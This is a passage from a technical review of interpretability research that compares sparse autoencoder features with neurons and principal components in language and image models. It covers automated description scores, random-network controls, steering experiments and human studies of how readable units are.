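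Detection is much cheaper than the older method, at about $590 to score 100,000 features with Llama compared with at least $3,600, according to Paulo and colleagues. Detection scores also correlate with human ratings of the descriptions about as well as the older scores do (rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing). The two scales are easy to confuse, though, and a score of 0.6 is good on the older method's correlation scale but poor for detection.

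Both methods can fail to detect that a description is too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" fits all the text that activates the feature, but also a lot of text that doesn't. A few random fragments will rarely include "stop", so the mistake goes unnoticed. In the terms used above, the feature is specific to "stop" but not sensitive to it, and the score mostly reflects specificity.

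### Where the claim for SAE features comes from

Cunningham and colleagues compared five kinds of unit in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small, six-layer language model. They scored 150 units of each kind: SAE features, the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components, and directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose readings are as statistically independent as possible. The SAE had 1,024 features, and each activation it took as input had 512 numbers.

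On average, SAE features scored far higher than the others in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. In layer 4 (counting from 0) they scored about as well as ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage over any of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in late layers, or that late features may be harder to describe from the input because their main role is to determine the next word. Their data don't show which explanation is correct.

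Individual scores varied widely. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, which is an arbitrary selection, scored as follows:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
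| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The neuron baseline was weak because the residual stream has no privileged basis, and its coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. Inside the fully connected layers, the SAEs still found many features that scored higher than the neurons, but many other features never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active enough to be scored.

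The comparison may also be unfair to PCA, because the descriptions are based on the fragments with the highest readings. They therefore cover at most one end of a component, and any negative readings in the test fragments would count against it. However, variance, which PCA uses to choose its directions, may be a poor guide to interpretability. Across the dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues trained, the variance of a feature's activations had almost no correlation with its score (0.02). Features with rare, large activations scored somewhat better. ICA favours such directions, which may be why it was the strongest alternative.

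When Cunningham and colleagues scored the descriptions on random fragments only, all scores dropped sharply, but SAE features stayed ahead, especially in early layers. They also concluded that the encoder's ability to ignore weak readings along a direction did not explain the SAE features' lead.

However, a dictionary with fewer features than the layer has dimensions produced features with similar scores. If the advantage came only from having more features than dimensions, it should have disappeared with the smaller dictionary. Sparsity seems to help even without the extra features.

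### SAEBench and its PCA baseline

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on larger models in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, mostly on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and put a PCA baseline in all their charts.

The baseline uses PCA on 200 million activations and treats every component as an SAE feature. The PCA matrix serves as the encoder, its transpose as the decoder, and the mean activation as the offset. Reconstruction is perfect because all the components are kept. But nearly every component is active on every token, so Gemma 2 2B has about 2,300 active units per token, compared with between 20 and 1,000 for the SAEs.

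**Reconstruction.** PCA wins by construction, which says nothing about whether its components mean anything.

Karvonen and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features scored significantly higher than descriptions of principal components, residual stream coordinates and neurons from the fully connected layers. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The test is a form of detection with 14 texts per unit, ten random and four chosen because they activate it. For a rarely active feature, answering "inactive" every time would be right for about 71 percent of the texts, so a score of 0.75 is only slightly above that baseline.

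**Sparse probing** measures whether a few units are enough to recognise a concept, such as the profession in a short biography. For each concept, one trains a simple classifier on only the k units whose average activation differs most between texts with and without it. SAE features beat principal components here too, and their lead grew substantially as k went from one to five. The result for k = 1 is more relevant to monosemanticity. A lead that grows with k suggests some concepts are spread over several SAE features.

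The other five tests measure absorption in a spelling task and the effects of removing or swapping units, for example to make a model forget dangerous biology while keeping its other knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, so the SAEs' lead in description scores doesn't extend to everything one might want from a unit.

There is also a question of fairness in the description test. Detection depends on a unit being inactive most of the time, and a principal component hardly ever is. Paulo and colleagues partly dealt with the equivalent problem for neurons by counting only the 32 most active neurons on each token. This raised the neurons' scores, but not by enough:

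| Model and unit | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain the lead over neurons. The SAEBench baseline doesn't correct PCA for sparsity, though one could in the same way, by keeping only the largest readings on each token.

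### Scores on random networks

A high score is supposed to mean that the SAE has found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and some versions kept the trained vectors that represent each token at the input. They then compared fuzzing scores for 100 features per SAE.

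In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained version scored clearly higher than the random ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if the token had appeared before. Scores then fell almost to chance.

A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and words are sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions in a text. An SAE can pick up that structure without the network having computed anything interesting. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features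 became more abstract.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with a similar experiment on Pythia-1B. SAEs from the trained model had only slightly higher description scores than SAEs from the random one, but did much better at sparse probing and at removing an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. On these two tests, SAEs from the random model were about as good as the raw residual stream coordinates, or worse. Part of the difference existed before any SAE was applied, because a classifier that used the whole residual stream was right 94 percent of the time with the trained model and 84 percent with the random one. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may capture more in trained networks, but object to treating an average description score as proof of it.

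The random-network control weakens claims about what a network has learned more than it weakens comparisons between units. A feature that responds to a single word in a random network is perfectly monosemantic, even if it is uninteresting. However, both sets of SAEs in the Pythia-1B experiment scored far above the residual stream coordinates. An SAE can therefore outscore coordinates in a network with no learned concepts, so a higher score isn't evidence that training put concepts into superposition.

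In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these features had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. When probing used only the single best feature per concept, partly random SAEs reached an accuracy of about 0.69, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

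I would be wrong to read this as "random directions do just as well", but the constraint is looser than it seems.

A direction that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction that was at right angles to that starting point. The encoder, which determines what activates the feature, was also free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, apart from its learned thresholds, about 30 percent of the features still scored above 0.7. That share is high for random directions but far below that of an ordinary SAE.

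Their test on artificial data is more worrying. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four captured about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all common ones. TopK, the type used in the diffusion studies above, recovered 43 percent. In theory, SAEs should have their main advantage on rare features, which are the ones they missed.

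### Do better descriptions go with better steering?

Researchers who edit images care more about what a feature does than about its description. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in language models. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each an average description score, using the SAEBench method, and an average steering score. To measure steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations while the model answered an instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

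The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.30, so in a random pair of the SAEs, the one with better descriptions also steers better about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was stronger among SAEs with about 50 active features (0.54) and absent among those with more than 500.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next word. Steering scores roughly doubled or more, rising from 0.13 to 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B, for example. They report that the link with interpretability vanished after this selection, based on a correlation of −0.07 between description scores and the percentage improvement in steering. But an SAE that starts with a low steering score has more room to improve, so this correlation doesn't show that the selected features steer equally well regardless of their description scores.

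The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a well-described feature steers better than a badly described one from the same dictionary. Paulo and colleagues looked at single features in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B and found a slight negative relation between fuzzing scores and how well a description predicted the effect of an intervention. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple description. A low description score is therefore a poor reason to reject a feature for editing.

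### What a high score says about monosemanticity

A high score is evidence that a short description predicts much of a unit's activity. This is easier for a monosemantic unit, but a description can name several things, so a unit that responds to more than one can also score well. The best of the five features in the table above responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names. It scored 0.57, in part because GPT-4's description named both.

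Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the most strongly activating examples were less accurate for weaker activations. Sampling examples from the whole range of activation strengths helped, but sometimes produced descriptions too vague to be useful.

The score does not detect absorption either. In SAEBench, larger dictionaries generally had better description scores, but absorption got worse with size for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

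*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how well units separate concepts without using written descriptions. It compares each unit's activations across texts with different known labels, and the score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 categories, the coordinates of Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.41, an SAE with about 16,000 features 0.62, and one with about 65,000 features 0.68. SAE features also overlapped less in a simpler test, which compared the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. All four parts of speech shared about 38 percent of the coordinates and 18 percent of the features in the smaller SAE.

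These results agree with the description scores and don't depend on a language model's wording. But a unit automatically scores 1 if all its activations fall under one label, which favours features that are rarely active. The labels are also broad, so a feature that responds to two unrelated kinds of company would still count as separating companies from everything else. Fereidouni and colleagues compared SAE features only with the model's own coordinates, so the main evidence here against principal components comes from the description scores and sparse probing.

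## Automated scores in image models

Most of the language-model tests have no counterpart in image generators. The closest is in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, where Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) scored SAE features and neurons in FLUX.1 Schnell using a language model that can also read images. FLUX.1 Schnell is a text-to-image diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters that can make an image in a single step.

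### The FLUX comparison

Their method carries the describe-then-check scoring of language models over to pictures. The researchers painted a unit's activations onto the generated images in blue. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then did two jobs in separate calls:

1. The explainer looks at several images with the active areas in blue. It notes what the blue covers in each image, then writes one description of what the areas have in common.
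2. The judge looks at a single image, again with the blue areas, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the description fits. Its prompt asks it to be very critical and to give vague or general descriptions a low score.

The TopK SAE had 64,000 features, 64 of them active at a time. Shabalin and colleagues trained it on the residual stream at layer 18, about halfway through the model. They compared its features with neurons from the fully connected layers and with a second kind of dictionary, described below.

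SAE features generally scored higher than neurons, but a few neurons scored very high. Shabalin and colleagues found that these neurons were active on connected areas of the image with a fixed meaning. They think such neurons probably help to cause what appears there, though they didn't test this. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues suggest that we should expect a mixture of good and bad neurons where there is a privileged basis. The scores are shown as histograms without averages, so it's hard to say how large the SAE's lead is.

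The judge saw only images that strongly activated the unit. The score therefore estimates specificity (as this report uses the term) at the top of the activation range and does not measure sensitivity. It also has no natural chance level, because the test includes no images on which the unit is inactive. A judge that always agreed would give every unit a perfect score, and the only safeguard against this is the instruction to be critical.

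The neurons came from inside the fully connected layers, which was a fairer choice than in some language-model comparisons. But the SAE features came from the residual stream, so the two sets of units differ in their place in the network as well as in kind. Training an SAE on the activations of the same neurons would have separated the effects of these two differences.

The second dictionary used inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA). ITDA builds its dictionary from real activation vectors, adding one whenever the existing entries reconstruct it poorly, rather than learning directions by gradual training. To describe a new activation, it searches for a good sparse combination of entries instead of using a learned encoder. The dictionary takes minutes to build, and in FLUX it generally reconstructed activations better than an SAE of similar size.

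ITDA features scored about as well as SAE features. But when Shabalin and colleagues examined them by hand, they found that ITDA features mostly captured colours, textures and regions of the image, while SAE features more often captured objects such as hats and faces. The similar scores make sense because the score measures how well a short description fits a feature. "Dark red areas" is short and accurate, and a judge can check it as easily as "hats". The score is therefore not enough to identify features for editing objects such as hats.

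Shabalin and colleagues also worry that their pipeline may reward features for tracking simple properties such as colour, much as SAEs trained on language models with random weights scored well by responding to single words. Nobody has tested SAEs on a version of FLUX with random weights. This control would be especially useful for FLUX because even a random network would probably give similar activations to patches of similar colour.

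### Dead features and the leading components

The FLUX study also uses PCA, but only as preparation for the SAE. Most of the variance in the residual stream lies in the first few dozen principal components, which Shabalin and colleagues say would be unusual in a language model. Without normalisation, more than 99 percent of the SAE's features were "dead", meaning they hardly ever activated. The SAE still explained over 60 percent of the variance, because it needed few features to reconstruct those few components. The remaining features, fewer than 1,000, seemed interpretable.

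The researchers dealt with this by whitening the activations, which gives every principal component the same variance. If v_i is the i-th component and λ_i its variance, the SAE receives

z_i = v_i · (h − μ) / √λ_i

in place of h. Its reconstruction error then becomes

‖z − ẑ‖² = Σ_i (v_i · (h − ĥ))² / λ_i

so an error along a low-variance component costs more than before. Suppose one component has variance 100 and another has variance 1. In the ordinary loss, missing a tenth of the first one's variance costs 10, and missing the second one completely costs only 1. After whitening, the costs are 0.1 and 1. The SAE now has a reason to learn features for the quieter directions, and fewer than 30 percent of the features in FLUX were dead.

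Rescaling each coordinate separately, without PCA, worked about as well, probably because the high-variance directions in FLUX line up with single coordinates of the residual stream. Shabalin and colleagues call this alignment perplexing, and it is unexpected in a space without a privileged basis. They suggest that these directions may encode the noise, the position in the image or a summary of the image. If so, the leading components could be quite specific but tell us little about what is in the picture. But the researchers didn't describe or score any component, so we can't use the study to rank principal components against neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

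SAEs trained on other models can also reconstruct activations well while using few of their features. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. One TopK SAE explained 99.97 percent of the variance while using only 1.5 percent of its features. A comparison of units that includes only live features would not show how many are unused. Subtracting the average activation before training generally brought more features into use.

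### Scoring a unit by the similarity of its images

Another approach scores units without written descriptions. If a unit responds to one thing, the images that activate it should resemble each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) measures this resemblance for units in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. CLIP doesn't generate images, but the paper compares sparse autoencoder features with neurons in more detail than has been done for any of the generators.

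Their monosemanticity score needs a second network to judge similarity, usually DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. Let s_nm be the cosine similarity that this network gives to images n and m. Let a_n be the unit's activation on image n, rescaled so that its lowest value over all images is 0 and its highest is 1. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

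MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

(The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. The text describes a weighted average, though, and a sparse feature could not get anywhere near the reported scores without one.)

The scores below cover five places in CLIP, two types of SAE and dictionaries between one and 64 times as wide as the layer.

| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Best unit, similarity from DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
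| Average unit, similarity from DINOv2 | 0.0135 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Average unit, similarity from a smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.52 to 0.63 |

The rescaling explains much of why neurons do so badly in the first row. A neuron here is a coordinate of the residual stream or of the final output. It is active to some degree on every image, so a typical image falls somewhere in the middle of its range and gets a substantial weight.

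Suppose that 1 percent of the images show parrots, that any two parrot images have a similarity of 0.8, and that all other pairs have a similarity of 0.0135. An SAE feature with weight 1 on parrots and 0 on everything else scores 0.8. A neuron with weight 1 on parrots and 0.5 on everything else scores about 0.014, because pairs of parrot images carry only 0.04 percent of the total pair weight. The images that activate each unit most strongly would all show parrots, so someone who looked only at those couldn't tell the units apart.

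The real neurons fit this explanation. Their scores barely differ (the standard deviation is at most 0.0004) and average 0.0135 in all five places, which is probably just the average similarity of two random images. A neuron that is half active on everything is arguably still a poor unit, and some neurons do look polysemantic, such as one that responds to both phones and rulers. But the score can't distinguish a bad neuron from a good one with a high background level. It would have the same problem with principal components, which Pach and colleagues didn't test.

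Even when an SAE's dictionary was no wider than the layer, about 90 percent of its features scored higher than the neurons, which agrees with the small-dictionary result of Cunningham and colleagues in language models. Stricter sparsity also raised the average score but lowered the share of variance explained. With one active feature per image, these were 0.37 and 31 percent, and with 50 they were 0.07 and 75 percent. The highest feature score rose with dictionary size and reached 1.00 in all the largest dictionaries. Some of these perfect scores may come from features that are active on only a couple of near-identical photos.

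Pach and colleagues checked the score against people's judgement. In each of 1,000 questions, annotators saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Their choices matched the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was only slightly better than chance when the two units had nearly equal scores, and rose above 90 percent when the scores differed most.

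A unit for a broad concept gets a low score even if it responds only to that concept, because two random animals look less alike than two koalas. In a Matryoshka SAE that Pach and colleagues trained on photos of plants and animals, the average score rose from 0.06 for the first and broadest group of features to 0.24 for the last. A measure that allows for breadth needs information about which things belong together.

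Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, took that knowledge from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For each unit they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. They then computed

coverage = classes that activate the unit / all ImageNet classes in that category

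A feature that is active on every kind of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1. Coverage falls if the feature misses some kinds of whale. It falls much further if the feature also responds to teapots, because the category must then be broad enough to include both whales and teapots. Coverage therefore measures sensitivity and specificity together, at the level of classes.

Across all layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original coordinates. The 479 included features for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. SAE features clearly did better, but only about one in a thousand passed this threshold. Olson and colleagues also studied Stable Diffusion, but they trained that SAE on the network that processes the prompt, so the result has little bearing on the units that generate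 the image.

### How studies of diffusion models measured specificity

Several groups have looked for specific features inside diffusion models, mostly without checking whether neurons or principal components would have done as well. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram added noise to photos, passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, and trained SAEs on the activations averaged over each image. For each of the 1,000 most active features, they took the ten images that activated it most and calculated the standard deviation of their class labels. A low value is supposed to mean that the feature responds mainly to one class.

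On a set of photos of 37 pet breeds, the values ranged from 8.59 in the best layer to 9.90 in the worst. If the breeds are numbered 1 to 37, the labels of ten random photos would have a standard deviation of about 10, so the average feature was not much better than chance at picking out a breed. It may still have been specific to something else, such as a pose or a grass background, and the example images include features of this kind. On ImageNet the values were between 25 and 36, far better than the value of around 280 that random photos would give. However, ImageNet gives neighbouring numbers to many related classes, so a feature that mixes several dog breeds also gets a low value.

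Kim and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each feature's top images shared a fine-grained, moderate or very coarse pattern, or no pattern. The answer was "none" for only 1 or 2 percent of features in every layer. GPT-4o might find some pattern in almost any ten pet photos, so asking the same question about random sets of photos would be a useful control. The study has no neuron baseline, and it uses PCA only to display the first three components as colours.

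*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) covers both neurons and SAE features. It constructs images that activate a unit instead of searching for existing ones. Starting from an image, the method adjusts its compressed version in 100 small steps, each of which increases the unit's activation. The neurons are single channels of one attention layer in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the SAE features come from the same layer.

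Most channels gave unclear pictures. Channel 25, for example, produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. The SAE features gave clearer ones, including roses, cables, waterfall foam and a human figure. One feature produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The images that activated it shared a composition along that diagonal but no object. The FLUX pipeline would probably have missed this feature, because its explainer describes what the blue areas cover.

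Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye, mainly on the first 30 units of each kind, and didn't count how many were clear. They also tuned the method separately for channels and features. Some of the units they call polysemantic may just be broad. They call channel 25 polysemantic because its dataset images mixed species, but all of those images showed animals, so it could be a reasonably specific unit for animal parts. A good "animal" feature would also count as polysemantic by that standard.

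*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE that rescales and shifts each activation according to the denoising step, so that one dictionary can serve all steps. It tested the SAE by replacing the activations of the diffusion transformer PixArt with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring the FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). The FID rose from 7.30 to 7.45; with an ordinary SAE, it rose to 7.93. This shows that the dictionary as a whole keeps most of what PixArt needs. *TIDE* did not measure specificity, and its evidence for single features, such as ones for shadows or an eagle's beak, consists of examples.

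A feature in a diffusion model can also be specific in time. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, started from the fact that most of an activation is predictable from an earlier step. They recorded six moments of each 50-step generation in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and, for every moment after the first, kept only the part that a linear prediction missed:

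r_t = h_t − (W_t h_{t−1} + b_t)

They then trained one SAE on the first activation and the five remainders together. Like whitening, this changes which errors count in training and therefore which features the SAE learns. Of the new features, 64 percent had at least three fifths of their effect at one of the five transitions, compared with 4 percent of the features from an SAE trained on the unprocessed sequence.

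To test whether this timing was real, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known moments. A simple classifier then predicted the moment from the change in feature strengths. It was right 45 percent of the time with the new features and 31 percent with the ordinary ones, compared with 25 percent for guessing. With the size of the change removed, the figures were 54 and 27 percent, and a classifier that used all the raw coordinates together reached 60 percent, so the features lose some of the timing information. Yeung and colleagues didn't test what their features mean, so a feature that acts at one moment may still mix several concepts.

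| Study | What it measured | Neurons compared? | Principal components compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shabalin and colleagues | fit of a written description | yes | no, used only to prepare the data |
| Pach and colleagues (CLIP) | similarity of the activating images | yes, as layer coordinates | no |
| Olson and colleagues (DINOv2) | match with WordNet categories | yes, as layer coordinates | no |
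| Kim and colleagues | spread of class labels | no | no, only displayed |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | constructed images, judged by eye | yes | no |
| Huang, Zhuo and colleagues | nothing for single features | no | no |
| Yeung and colleagues | concentration in time | no, only all coordinates together | no |
| Xu and colleagues | effect inside and outside an edited region | no | no |

The biggest gap in this evidence is in the last column. Claims that SAE features are more monosemantic than principal components in image generators are based on results from language models or on theory.

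### Steering with single features

Shabalin and colleagues also steered FLUX by adding a feature's direction to a chosen area of the image. The effect usually matched the images that activated the feature, but only if the prompt already suited the feature. For example, an anime-style feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting a feature could remove at most small details. They suggest that each image may have its own local set of usable features.

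There may also be a simpler reason. They trained most of their SAEs on single-step generations, which start from pure noise, but steered the first five of seven steps in their examples. The later steps may have been too different for the same directions to work. Either way, "anime style" describes what activates this feature better than it describes the feature's effect on images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's diagonal feature had a similar problem, since adding it to the activations produced images with no consistent diagonal.

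Xu and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 1,000 image edits, such as making a dress red or a table wooden. They matched each request to a single SAE feature by comparing the request's text with the image patches that activated the feature. They then added the feature's direction only inside the object to be changed. They used SigLIP 2, an image-text model, to measure how much closer the object came to the request, and a perceptual distance to measure how much the rest of the picture changed.

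For comparison, they also generated an image from a prompt that described the desired result, and used the difference between its activations and the original activations as a direction. This dense direction isn't limited to one feature, and it has the advantage of being computed using a prompt for the desired result. The table gives ranges over 15 SAEs for the better of their two matching methods, with all values multiplied by 1,000.

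| Model | Gain in the object, SAE feature | Gain, dense direction | Change elsewhere, SAE feature | Change elsewhere, dense direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 26 to 33 | 39 | 153 to 176 | 147 |
| SANA (several steps) | 25 to 30 | 35 | 230 to 255 | 219 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 16 to 23 | 29 | 47 to 56 | 60 |

One feature, chosen without access to the answer, achieved up to 86 percent of the dense direction's gain. But in both SANA models, every SAE changed the object less than the dense direction did and disturbed the surroundings more.

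This may be partly due to how Xu and colleagues set the strength of each edit. They picked whatever strength brought the object closest to the request, regardless of the damage elsewhere in the image. In one example with a red dress, doubling the strength did not improve the dress further and nearly doubled the change around it. It would be fairer to compare the two directions at strengths that improve the object equally. Xu and colleagues themselves attribute the side effects to choosing a feature by what activates it, when the side effects depend on what its direction adds to the network.

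## Human judgements of neurons and dictionary features

The automated scores come from one network being evaluated with another. Several groups have instead shown people the images that activate a unit and tested whether those people could tell what it responds to. Most of these studies are on image classifiers, and the earliest tested only neurons.

### Guessing which photo activates a neuron

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, devised the test that most later studies adapted. They showed people images that strongly activate a neuron, usually next to images that hardly activate it. People then had to pick which of two new photos also strongly activates the neuron, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

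For neurons in Inception V1, an early image classifier, people were right 92 percent of the time when the examples were photos and 82 percent when they were synthetic images, which an algorithm had adjusted to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. With no examples, they were close to chance. Experts did no better than laypeople. People did slightly better on neurons chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference wasn't significant.

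Those experiments had only 10 and 23 participants. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test with 767 neurons from nine classifiers and collected more than 130,000 answers. With photos as examples, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every model. Bigger models and more training data didn't improve accuracy, and no newer model was easier to interpret than Inception V1, which was almost a decade old.

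Neurons therefore looked fairly readable, but the test was easy because one of the two new photos was among the most activating in the collection and the other was among the least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photos, accuracy fell sharply. Both studies tested only neurons, so they could not show whether some other unit would have been easier to read.

### Pairing each neuron with a dictionary feature

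Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) gave neurons and dictionary features the same test in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. The March 2026 version of the paper describes three online experiments with 481 recruits and 16,835 responses. The results come from the 392 recruits who passed the attention checks, but the response total seems to include those who failed, since it is exactly 35 per recruit. The experiments covered 80 neurons from each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, spread over many layers. Each participant saw only neurons or only dictionary features.

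In each trial, nine photos on the right of the screen strongly activate the unit, and nine on the left are there for contrast. Two more photos appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one that shares a visual pattern with the photos on the right. The task is easy if the photos on the right have something obvious in common, and hard if they are a mixture. The share of correct answers therefore measures how coherent the unit's top images look, but not the unit's sensitivity.

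The researchers found a partner for each neuron in four steps:

1. Take the 300 photos that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Record the activations of the neuron's whole layer on these photos, and learn a dictionary of ten features from them.
3. Keep the feature that is most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Take the neuron's 2,500 most activating and 400 least activating photos, rank them again by the chosen feature, and use this ranking to pick the photos for the trials.

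The dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which is a simpler method than an SAE. If each row of a table A holds one activation vector, NMF looks for two smaller tables Z and D that minimise

‖A − Z Dᵀ‖, with no negative numbers in Z or D

Each activation is then roughly a sum z_1 d_1 + … + z_10 d_10, where the d's are the features and the z's are their strengths. This looks like the decoder of an SAE, except that NMF features cannot have negative entries. NMF also has no explicit sparsity penalty, although its strengths tend to be sparse. Colin and colleagues chose NMF because activations after a ReLU are never negative, and because SAE training is sensitive to its settings.

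The pairing somewhat favours the dictionary features, because NMF fits them to the neuron's own top photos and only one feature in ten goes into the test. If a neuron responds to both trams and corn, the feature paired with it may respond only to trams. The experiments can show that a typical neuron has a more coherent direction near it, but not that most features in a large dictionary are coherent.

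The researchers considered choosing the feature at random, but that might have picked one that captures only noise. They also considered choosing the feature that mattered most to the classifier, but that would have favoured the dictionary, because they hadn't chosen the neurons that way.

### The results

| Experiment | Dictionary features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| I: ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
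| II: ResNet50, contrast photos matched for category | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III: VGG16, contrast photos matched for category | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The dictionary features did significantly better in all three experiments. The margins of error are about 1.5 points either way.

The differences in accuracy understate the gaps, because guessing alone gives 50 percent. If participants either recognise the pattern or guess, the share of trials in which they recognise it is twice the accuracy, minus one. In the second experiment, that share is 70 percent for dictionary features and 52 percent for neurons. In VGG16, it is 63 percent and 54 percent. By this measure, neurons are harder to interpret than dictionary features, but people still recognised a pattern in more than half of the neuron trials.

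The second experiment addressed a shortcut that the researchers noticed in the first. In one neuron trial, the contrast photos showed monkeys, so a participant could conclude that the neuron wasn't about monkeys and choose on that basis, without knowing what it responded to. To prevent this, the researchers looked for contrast photos with the same category labels as the strongly activating ones. Where they found too few, they moved up as many as four steps to broader categories in WordNet. This worked for all but one unit, though the match gets looser with every step.

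Only the score for neurons dropped, by 2.6 points, which suggests that the shortcut had helped neurons more. Different people took part in each experiment, so part of the change may be chance. After looking through the trials by hand, Colin and colleagues concluded that they had only partly removed the problem.

They also checked that the classifiers use the dictionary features. For a unit v and an image x, they computed

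importance = v · ∂f(x)/∂v

which multiplies the unit's activation by the rate at which the score for the image's class changes with it. In ResNet50, the dictionary features and their partner neurons were about equally important. In VGG16, the dictionary features were slightly more important. This is an estimate from gradients, and nobody actually changed the units to see what would happen.

Dictionary features also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, with a correlation between accuracy and depth of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionaries grows with depth. That may be true, but finding a significant correlation for dictionary features and not for neurons doesn't establish that the two correlations differ. With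 about 80 units of each kind, 0.38 and 0.24 are too close to tell apart.

In the language model Pythia-70M, the lead of SAE features over other units shrank with depth. It is also unclear what either trend implies for an image generator, because its last layers are closest to the pixels.

### Why the two networks changed places

People recognised the dictionary features of ResNet50 more often than those of VGG16 (85.1 against 81.5 percent). They recognised the neurons of VGG16 slightly more often than those of ResNet50 (77.1 against 76.2 percent), but that difference was not significant. VGG16's neurons also scored higher in an earlier automated version of the two-photo test, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published in 2024 (89.3 against 87.4 percent). Judged by neurons alone, VGG16 would therefore seem as readable as ResNet50 or more so.

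Colin and colleagues explain this by how widely each network spreads a pattern over its neurons. They measured the spread with an axis-alignment score:

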